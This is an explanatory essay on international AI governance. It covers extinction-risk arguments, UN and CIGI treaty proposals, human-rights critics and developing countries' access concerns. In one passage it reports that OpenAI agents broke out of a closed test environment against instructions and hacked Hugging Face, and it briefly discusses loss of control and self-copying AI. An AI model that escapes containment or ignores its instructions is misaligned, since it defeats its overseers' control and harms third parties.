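The example counts only people alive today. Some philosophers also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If humanity's survival would allow 100 trillion more people to live, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 100,000 lives in expectation. A government could use this calculation to justify letting 50,000 people die now for a reduction in risk too small to detect.

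Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. The man doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Most people think this reasoning is flawed, though philosophers disagree about why.

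The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. A ban on advanced AI might leave humanity without a tool that could stop a deadly pandemic, so the ban has a small chance of causing extinction too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to strong forms of precaution, which he called "paralyzing" because they forbid both regulation and inaction.

Supporters usually reply that the probabilities are not tiny. The Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation" at 10 to 25 per cent. Not all such catastrophes would end in extinction, but if only a tenth did, the risk of extinction would still be 1 to 2.5 per cent, well above the level at which the treaty in the example is worth its cost.

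Surveys give similar figures, but supporters sometimes report them loosely. Druzin and colleagues write that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or more. Their footnotes cite two different surveys, so the people who feared a catastrophe may not be the ones who gave those odds. Glenn's claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction is second-hand.

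The reply works against Pascal's mugging if the estimates are roughly right, since a 1 per cent risk is much like other risks that governments insure against, but it doesn't help if the estimates are guesses. Druzin and colleagues make a weaker claim, that governments cannot ignore the risk because its probability is unclear, but an unclear probability could turn out to be very small. The problem also arises if the risk is large but a policy barely reduces it. A non-binding resolution that reduced the risk by one in ten million would still save 800 lives in expectation.

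### Do states already have a legal duty to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though no treaty mentions it. They base this on the precautionary principle and the right to life.

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is the best-known version of the precautionary principle, and treaties on climate, biodiversity and chemicals contain similar rules. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues think the warnings of AI experts meet that standard.

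The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interprets it as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must license and supervise dangerous activities. These duties help the argument made by Druzin and colleagues, because human rights treaties bind states and not companies. If a company built a dangerous system, its government would break a treaty by failing to regulate it, even if the company broke none.

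#### Where the legal argument is weak

The precautionary principle may not apply to AI. The Rio text refers to environmental degradation, and some scholars think the principle covers nothing else in general international law. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. Other scholars think it permits regulation but does not require it. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them, but the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read precaution as reversing the burden of proof in this way.

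The human rights cases don't fully support the argument either. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their home life and culture, but not their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government with AI companies could likewise argue that it still has time to act.

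Also, nobody can enforce the duty against the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, and the United States does not let individuals bring complaints under it. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life binds every state as customary law, but this doesn't give anyone a court in which to sue.

Even a government that accepted the duty would have wide discretion over how to meet it, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. The right to life can also support faster AI development. UNESCO's Recommendation encourages states to use AI to protect health and life, so a government could defend a permissive policy by arguing that new medicines would save lives.

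The weaker reading of the precautionary principle still has a practical use. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body said a government could rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that kept an AI product off its market for safety reasons could make a similar argument in a trade dispute. The legal argument for precaution is more convincing as a defence for governments that want to regulate than as a way to compel others to do so.

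### The main proposals

Most supporters want new rules as well. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the warnings from technology companies' own leaders call for urgent international legal work. The proposals below differ widely in how much they would require.

#### The report for the Council of Presidents

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly consists of the Assembly's former presidents. It can advise the UN but cannot speak for it, so NDTV's headline, *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, overstates the official weight of its work. In 2024 the Council asked for a panel of experts on AGI because earlier UN work had focused on more limited systems.

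Glenn chaired the nine-member panel, which included Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's own Panel, and Jaan Tallinn of the Advisory Body. It released its report on 28 May 2025 and submitted it to the Assembly's president, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The members wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

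- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and give member states early warnings
- an international system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention with risk tiers, licences, joint research facilities and red lines
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible

Member states would decide whether to hold the session and what to negotiate afterwards. A warning from the observatory could prompt them to act. Under the convention, a system's risk tier would determine the response, but the panel did not specify which abilities would put a system in each tier.

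Certification would be the main check on compliance, but it is the least developed part of the report. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) contains long extracts from the report, but the paragraph under the certification heading only repeats an earlier passage about urgency. The Dutch translation, *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (UNCPGA, 2025), has the same gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a presentation for the Council, Glenn (2026) explained briefly that certifiers would verify that a system follows human values, stays under control and doesn't deceive people. He did not say who the certifiers would be or what would happen to a system that failed.

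The special session was still a proposal in May 2026, when Glenn suggested that member states request one. He also mentioned a draft treaty on AI and AGI, led by José Jaime Villalobos of the Future of Life Institute. An earlier letter, described in Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, had proposed a convention with separate parts for AGI and for narrower AI.

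Glenn's presentation quotes Bengio as saying that the UN's Panel had no working group on AGI and that its members worried much more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power. Bengio expected the Panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. The Panel's preliminary report in July went further than he expected and discussed the lack of reliable control methods.

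#### CIGI's framework convention

The Council's experts cited CIGI's much more detailed proposal for a framework convention. In this kind of treaty, states agree on general aims and then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems, as they did with climate change. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, including one on safety that would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Risk to global public safety | International rule |
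|---|---|
| Negligible | None, though countries may regulate the system themselves |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until safety methods improve |

Several new bodies would share the work. A scientific commission would estimate how dangerous different kinds of systems are, and a political council would decide how much danger to allow in each tier. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit national regulators and monitor both governments and companies. An adjudicator would settle disputes, and the council could impose sanctions.

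Suppose a company plans to train a model more powerful than any before it. The commission would assess its risk from tests of similar models and the computing power the company intends to use. If the risk looked manageable, a national regulator could grant a licence after checking the company's cybersecurity and obtaining an independent safety evaluation. If estimates ranged from manageable to unacceptable, the most cautious estimate would apply, and the company would have to wait. Moving to another member country wouldn't help, because every member would apply the same standards. The regime would also try to keep the necessary computing power from developers in countries that had not joined.

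The tiers depend on measuring risk, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that the methods are "in their infancy". They suggest looking at other industries, such as nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. That limit would be far too generous for extinction, because a one in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people means 800,000 expected deaths a year. Nobody can yet measure an AI system's risk that precisely, and experts disagree so much that a rule based on the most cautious estimate might prohibit nearly every new frontier model. Cass-Beggs and colleagues see an advantage in this rule, since it would give developers a reason to improve the measurements.

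#### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for less institutional structure. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. More than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, had signed it when it was published on 22 September 2025, according to *Global call for AI red lines*.

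The signatories left the choice of prohibitions to governments but gave examples. Some concern uses, such as mass surveillance, social scoring and putting AI in command of nuclear weapons. Others concern the system's behaviour. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* mentions a ban on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission, and on systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control.

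Governments would decide where the lines are, and an independent organisation would implement the agreement. The call also proposes "robust, auditable" verification but doesn't describe it in detail. Different lines would need different checks. Inspectors could put a model in an isolated network with a spare server to test whether it copies itself. To find out whether a government uses AI for mass surveillance, they would need access to its police and intelligence services, which few governments would grant.

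By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had not reached such an agreement. The closest they came was in September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission said they wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). This appears to be the declaration that Aguirre attributed to 22 countries. It requested rules but did not prohibit anything. *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the UN chief made this request in late November, so the year would end nearly 11 months after the Red Lines deadline.

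#### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Guterres and Sam Altman of OpenAI have suggested an AI agency like the IAEA, and the Council's experts wanted the proposal studied. None provided a full design, but the IAEA's procedures give a good idea of what such an agency would involve.

Countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors visit, measure the material and check cameras and seals. If material is missing or a government blocks an inspection, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare a breach and report it to the Security Council.

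An AI agency would most likely count the specialised chips that companies use to train frontier models, instead of uranium. Governments could declare their large data centres, and operators could keep records of every big training run. Inspectors would compare those records with the number of chips and the electricity used. An undeclared data centre, or an unlicensed run above an agreed amount of computing power, would trigger an investigation. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

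CIGI's proposed agency would work mostly through national regulators and issue licences itself only where a country had no regulator. The IAEA model leaves the final decision on punishment to the Security Council, where the United States or China could veto action against itself. Under CIGI's plan a new council would decide, but it could bind only the countries that had joined.

#### The Future of Life Institute's demands

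The Future of Life Institute wants individual governments to act without waiting for a UN agency. In September 2026 Aguirre called on every country to do four things immediately:

- require AI companies to obtain a licence before developing a system and again before releasing it, by guaranteeing that it is safe and controllable
- make companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
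- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself
- exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from the national market

National authorities would decide whether to grant a licence, and companies would have to provide the evidence. The plan would have some force abroad because countries could exclude unlicensed models from their markets. If the European Union refused to admit an unlicensed American model, its developer would have to comply or lose European customers, regardless of the US government's position.

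But market exclusion can't stop a system from causing a catastrophe before anyone sells it, and a company might willingly give up a small country's market. The demands therefore work best if most large economies adopt them. Licensing would also be very strict in practice, because no developer of highly autonomous systems can yet give the guarantee it requires.

### Transparency and fairness as aims or as means

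All five proposals include some transparency or fairness, though to different degrees. The entries for an IAEA-style agency are based on the assumption that it would copy the IAEA.

| Proposal | Transparency | Fairness between people | Fairness between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Presidents report | Early warnings to member states; certification | Warns of lost privacy and manipulation, without specific remedies | Access to AGI and a fair share of its benefits |
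| CIGI convention | Independent safety tests and inspections | No protocol on discrimination | Protocols on access, shared income and a say in decisions |
| Red Lines call | Auditable checks; a possible ban on AI that secretly poses as human | Possible bans on social scoring and mass surveillance | Little beyond common rules for all |
| IAEA-style agency | Declarations to inspectors, largely confidential | Outside its main task | Help with peaceful uses of the technology |
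| Future of Life Institute's demands | Evidence of safety for licensing authorities | Liability for harm | Not among the four demands |

Transparency in these plans mainly serves safety, because the information would go to governments and inspectors, not to people affected by an algorithm's decision. The possible ban on AI that poses as a person is an exception, because people have an interest in knowing whom they are talking to even when there is no danger.

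Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat fairness between countries as an aim in itself and make sharing the benefits of AI one of their convention's three main objectives. They want governments to commit to sharing before the profits arrive, when no government yet knows how much it would have to give up. The Council's experts also include benefit sharing among their convention's purposes. The Red Lines call does more for individuals. A ban on social scoring would protect people from unjust treatment even if AI could never threaten humanity's survival, and the same is true of the Future of Life Institute's demand for liability.

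The distinction matters when safety conflicts with the other aims. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect rules against the open release of models that could cause widespread harm, even in their optimistic scenario, where AI advances slowly and control methods improve. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, let outsiders study how a system works and let researchers in poorer countries build on it without paying an American or Chinese company. Someone who values openness only as a means to safety would have no reason to object to such a rule, but a government that depends on open models for access to AI would have one.

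## The view that present harms and company accountability should come first

Some of the best-known researchers on AI's social effects think governments should deal first with the harm that AI companies are already doing. They include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and many human rights organisations take a similar position. They point to harms that academics and journalists have documented for years, and to existing laws that governments could enforce.

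### How the dispute began in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who responded three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

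At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the statement that the Advisory Body later cited. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". According to Undark, the signatories included technology executives and hundreds of people who identified themselves as AI scientists. The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the executives believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once.

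A June editorial in the journal *Nature* also urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The journal's editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied in July with *Nature and the Machines* (2023), which objected to pushing the question of existential risk aside. Price later developed the reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

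The critics were making four claims, which often appear together but need different evidence.

#### People already harmed have a stronger claim

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute, list many of the harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. A man arrested because of a false facial recognition match can name the police force responsible and ask a court for compensation, but nobody can yet identify a system that will cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

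This is partly a moral claim. A government that is failing to protect someone's rights now seems to owe that person more than it owes people it might fail later. The point is persuasive against arguments that count trillions of people who may never be born, and Gebru and her co-authors were attacking longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The point is weaker against the expected-loss argument when that argument counts only people alive today. A hypothetical AI disaster that killed everyone in 2035 would kill people who are already alive, including the man in the example.

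The critics also say the evidence that AI threatens human extinction is poor. According to a summary on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, contrasts "unsubstantiated extinction claims" with established methods of risk assessment. An engineer assessing an aircraft lists the ways each part could fail and estimates how often each failure will happen, but nobody has a comparable analysis for human extinction by AI.

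Price replies that the two sides shouldn't need equally strong evidence. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments treat many suspected heart attacks in people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks the risk of extinction is like a suspected heart attack, so anyone who wants to set it aside needs a very good case. That is a sound reason to investigate the danger, but a government would still have to decide how to divide its budget between that investigation and helping the people AI has already harmed.

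One of the critics' claims now looks weak. Hanna and Bender denied that language models could reason and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, a fortune-telling toy. But in July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed "expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science" among the abilities of current systems. The documented harms, such as people being jailed over false facial recognition matches, don't depend on whether language models can reason.

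#### Warnings advertise the product

Gebru argues that when companies warn their products could end civilisation, they are also telling investors how powerful those products are. She repeated this charge on 1 October 2026, shortly after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". The science writer Philip Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing extinction by AI as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

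The charge is difficult to test because sincere and cynical executives could say the same things. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that also fears extinction. He said in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that there were reasons to be cynical about the company leaders but that he thought they were sincere. The question from 2023 about why they don't shut down their data centres is still awkward for them, though one answer is that the companies are racing each other.

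A claim that serves as advertising can still be accurate. Even if every executive were exaggerating for money, outsiders would need to find out what the systems can do. The Panel's report describes both unreliable systems and rapidly improving ones. An unreliable system can be dangerous if people give it enough power.

#### Fear gives companies influence over the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules that should restrain it to its own advantage. Fear of extinction could help AI companies do this in two ways. An established company might support licences that smaller rivals can't afford. An article in The Conversation suggested a motive of this kind, noting that many prominent people who wanted regulation had ties to established AI companies and that competitors had already replicated the process behind ChatGPT. Or a company might offer to police itself and shift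 lawmakers' attention from its liability for current products towards future machines. Gebru made the second argument in 2026, when she accused the companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation".

Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations told the British prime minister that big technology companies dominated the event. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports their complaint that the organisers had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". The signatories included Amnesty International and Access Now, according to Ekklesia.

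In September 2026, six days after the company leaders briefed the Security Council, Amodei and other technology executives joined President Trump in signing voluntary safety standards, according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). This is close to what Gebru describes. But Trump already opposed binding international rules, so the companies may not have needed fears of extinction to get a voluntary agreement. Some of those who fear extinction most also want compulsory licences and criminal liability for executives, which few companies would choose for themselves.

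#### Talk of dangerous machines hides the companies' decisions

If a newspaper reports that "the AI discriminated against her", readers may forget that one company built the system and another chose to use it. Gebru and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain how grammar contributes to this forgetting. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb makes the system look like a speaker with intentions. They argue that such descriptions affect which roles people allow AI systems to have.

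Company accountability is hardest to apply when a system does something its developer told it not to do. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment, despite explicit instructions not to go online, and then hacked Hugging Face. Democracy Now! described agents from several companies as having "gone rogue". A critic would say that OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and designed the barrier that failed, and that calling the agents "rogue" obscures those decisions.

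But saying "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would also be misleading, because it suggests that the staff intended the hack. An investigator trying to prevent another incident needs to know that the agents ignored their instructions. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can act with some independence while people remain responsible for its design and use. Under that definition, regulators can investigate a loss of control and still make the company pay for the damage.

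### What rights groups asked for at the 2026 Dialogue

At the Geneva Dialogue, Franco Giandana Gigena of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, asked for binding rules on AI surveillance and a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights law or the laws of war (*Oral Statement*, 2026). He criticised "a handful of companies" for putting faster AI development ahead of every other concern, and did not mention extinction.

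Two coalitions from the global South also focused on corporate power. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* called for AI development that is led by the global South and respects human rights and environmental limits. According to CADE, the coalitions said that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. The Panel gives similar figures by country, with the United States hosting 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China hosting 15 per cent.

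The company leaders' appearance at the Security Council brought extinction back into the discussion. On 2 October 2026, MAP-AI, a project on public participation in AI governance, published an open letter endorsed by 80 organisations and experts. The signatories welcomed the growing attention to AI's risks, including the company leaders' warnings, but wanted it to reinforce the work on documented harms rather than displace it. People who put present harms first don't all agree about future risks, and Gebru had called the extinction claims overblown a day earlier.

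Governments disagree about human rights too. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements they gave to the Dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc that includes most UN member states, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its joint statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye in theirs. A framework based on human rights would therefore need support from many governments that prioritized other things in Geneva.

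### The framework they want

The MAP-AI signatories want AI companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims should have access to a remedy. The principles are not a treaty, so companies are legally required to follow them only where national law says so.

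The five coalitions whose report the Global Network Initiative published in July 2026 propose that a company assess a system's effects on human rights before releasing it, involve the people it could hurt in the assessment, and publish the result. Liability rules would help a victim trace the harm to a particular design choice and would divide responsibility among the companies involved. Someone who lost a benefit because of an automated decision could challenge the decision within a reasonable time, and an identifiable person would have to be accountable for it. Governments would also prohibit the uses the coalitions list as red lines, such as social scoring.

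For example, a city that wanted to use software to detect welfare fraud would first have to check whether the software wrongly flagged people in some groups more often than others. If it did, the city would have to fix the problem or abandon the software. If the software later flagged a claimant by mistake, the claimant could appeal to a named official and seek compensation from the city or the developer.

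The UN would have a fairly modest role. The MAP-AI signatories prefer several connected initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. The coalitions want more money for the UN Human Rights Office and want governments to account for their AI policies in the Human Rights Council's regular reviews. The Office has begun a project on building human rights checks into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

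Much of the framework would use existing law. Civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, said in a 2023 statement that the first step must be "real enforcement of existing laws". The Panel also concludes that most of the necessary instruments already exist. It cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which found that human rights considerations had guided them effectively. But these authorities can fine companies, and regulators in many other countries have much weaker powers.

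The coalitions also want a precautionary approach to be the baseline for developing and using AI. Druzin and colleagues rely on the same principle to argue for action to prevent human extinction. Both would make developers look for serious harm before it happens, though they have different harms in mind.

### Who would be responsible for AI-generated abuse images

The Panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The charity's figure covers only material it examined, whereas the first figure is an estimate of victims, many of whose images no investigator will ever see.

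Several companies can contribute to a single case. The Panel notes that abuse images have accidentally entered some training data, and that offenders can fine-tune open-weight models (train them further) to produce more. Suppose a boy uses an app to make a sexual image from a 13-year-old classmate's school photograph and posts it online. The app's maker built it on another company's open-weight model. The table applies the Guiding Principles and the coalitions' proposals to this case.

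| Who | Duty | What could make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the training data | Find and remove abuse images before anyone trains a model on the data | National criminal law, where it covers such data |
| Developer of the model | Assess the risk to children and test the model before release | A national law requiring assessments |
| Maker of the app | Remove the function and compensate the girl | A ban on such apps, and liability law |
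| Platform where the boy posts it | Take the image down and give the girl an easy way to complain | National law on online content |
| The boy | Not make or share the image | Criminal or juvenile law |
| The girl's government | Outlaw such images, supervise the companies and provide a remedy | Treaties on children's rights |

Only the government's duty comes directly from international law. Nearly every state has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires governments to protect children from sexual exploitation. The United States has not ratified it, though it has joined a separate protocol on child sexual abuse material. If the girl's government has passed no law on synthetic images, she may be unable to enforce any of the companies' duties. In World Vision's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), child rights groups asked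 governments to go beyond commitments and regulate. The child safety pledge that Guterres proposed in Geneva could take effect sooner than legislation, but it would apply only to companies that sign it.

Open-weight models are the hardest part of the chain to regulate. Once an offender has downloaded one, the developer can't withdraw it or see what the offender does with it. The developer's duty therefore has to apply before release, and a strict duty could discourage companies from releasing open models at all. Access Now wants enough openness in AI development for countries in the global South to build their own expertise, so it would have to weigh that aim against protecting children. Supporters of strict rules to prevent extinction face much the same choice between openness and safety.

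### Replies from people who fear extinction

The two concerns are compatible in principle. Price argues that responsible regulation has to deal with both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argue for discussing present harms and extinction together, partly because solving current problems could help to prevent an extinction threat. A developer legally required to test whether someone could fine-tune its model to make abuse images would need staff, procedures and outside reviewers, which it could also use to test whether the model helps with biological weapons.

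Many critics already accept some of this. The groups behind the 2023 statement wanted governments to regulate "the full range of risks", and the 2026 coalitions would prohibit AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. But aims that are compatible in principle can still compete for the same officials and money. Price himself accepts that resources are limited and governments have to choose. Whether attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms is an empirical question.

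Many people who warn of extinction also have no obvious stake in an AI company. Brauner and Chan point out that more than 100 AI professors signed the 2023 statement. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both critics of corporate power, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Phillips, writing in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, defended them against others on the left who call such warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps a technology's sellers by making it sound more powerful. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Volker Türk, who heads the UN office that the rights groups want to strengthen, has given a similar warning.

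This makes it hard to believe that the industry invented the fear. It doesn't refute the claim about influence, since a company can use a fear that others sincerely hold. Independence from AI companies can also be partial. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute when it published its 2023 letter, according to Reuters, and Musk has his own AI business.

The case for company accountability doesn't depend on who is right about extinction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have so much power over humanity's future, whether or not AI will destroy it. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that officials from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk from their products at a New York City hearing in October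 2026. People worried about extinction would want a better answer, as would people who only want to know which company to sue.

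## The view that access and development should come first

People who fear extinction and people who want to hold AI companies accountable both ask governments to restrain AI. Many developing countries worry more about getting too little of it, or getting it only on a few foreign suppliers' terms. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (2026), told the Geneva Dialogue that AI was "first and foremost, a development issue". She agreed that transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias were essential, but said countries needed practical support to apply them. She did not mention extinction or loss of control.

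Supporters of this view hope that AI can make up for shortages of doctors, teachers and money. Software in India has screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and helped save thousands from preventable blindness, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It worked because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified. Estimates of the wider benefit vary widely. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), the World Bank has said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates a gain of about 4 per cent over a decade for sub-Saharan Africa, and only under the right conditions.

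### The AI divide in figures

The AI divide usually means the gap between countries that have access to AI and those that don't. The Panel also includes gaps in the ability to build, inspect and regulate it. The figures below come from the Panel, speakers in Geneva and Guterres's 2025 United Nations report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*.

| Measure | Figure | Source and date |
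|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | United States 75%, China 15%, all others 10% | Panel, for 2025 |
| Notable new AI models | United States 59, China 35, all others 13 | Panel, for 2025 |
| Africa's share of the world's data centres | Under 2% | Libya's delegation, July 2026 |
| Share of global AI investment going to Latin America and the Caribbean | 1% | Costa Rica's minister, July 2026 |
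| People offline | 2.2 billion | Costa Rica's minister, for 2025 |
| Languages | More than 7,000 spoken, of which AI development reflects a small fraction | Panel, July 2026 |
| Countries absent from major AI governance discussions | 118 | UN Conference on Trade and Development, cited by the Panel in July 2026 |
| UN member states without a national AI strategy | 59%, and 84% of the least developed countries | United Nations, for 2024 |

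The figure of 118 matches the Advisory Body's count. It doesn't mean that these countries stay away from UN talks, since 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. Attending can be expensive, though, and in April the Group of 77 (2026) and China asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives.

AI systems could support more languages. The Panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations needed to include them, though someone would still have to pay for the data sets and tests.

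Developing countries also differ greatly. India's national programme has 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, and plans to add 24,000 more, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*. Saudi Arabia's minister told the Dialogue that his country aimed for 6 gigawatts of capacity within a few years. A country without reliable electricity has very different needs, even if its diplomats support the same statement.

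### Why governments fear dependence

Suppose a health ministry in a small country uses an American company's model to advise nurses. The company can raise the price, change the model or end the service. If the model gives bad advice about a local disease, the ministry can't inspect it to find out why. The company may also have trained the model on the country's health records, so the ministry would be paying for something its citizens helped to make.

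The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, makes this complaint about data in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Mohamed Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, compared data to natural resources and said Africans refused to let others exploit it without sharing the benefits. He presented this as part of a unified African position, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

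Some of the obstacles are within Africa. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argues that foreign jurisdictions gain more from African data than Africans do, but also blames fragmentation and difficulty carrying out the African Union's data policy and continental AI strategy. Lesotho chairs the African Union's committee on communications technology, and its deputy prime minister said in its national statement that many African countries had plenty of data but had not organised it for use in AI.

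Other governments stress who makes the decisions. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". At India's AI summit in February, Brazil warned against domination by a few large technology companies and called for UN-based governance that includes the global South. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026) describes an article in which two Indian officials call for developing countries to move from being "AI takers" to "AI makers". India took a broader position in Geneva, where its minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called for human oversight, respect for human rights and action against misuse, as reported in The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights,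 prevent misuse*.

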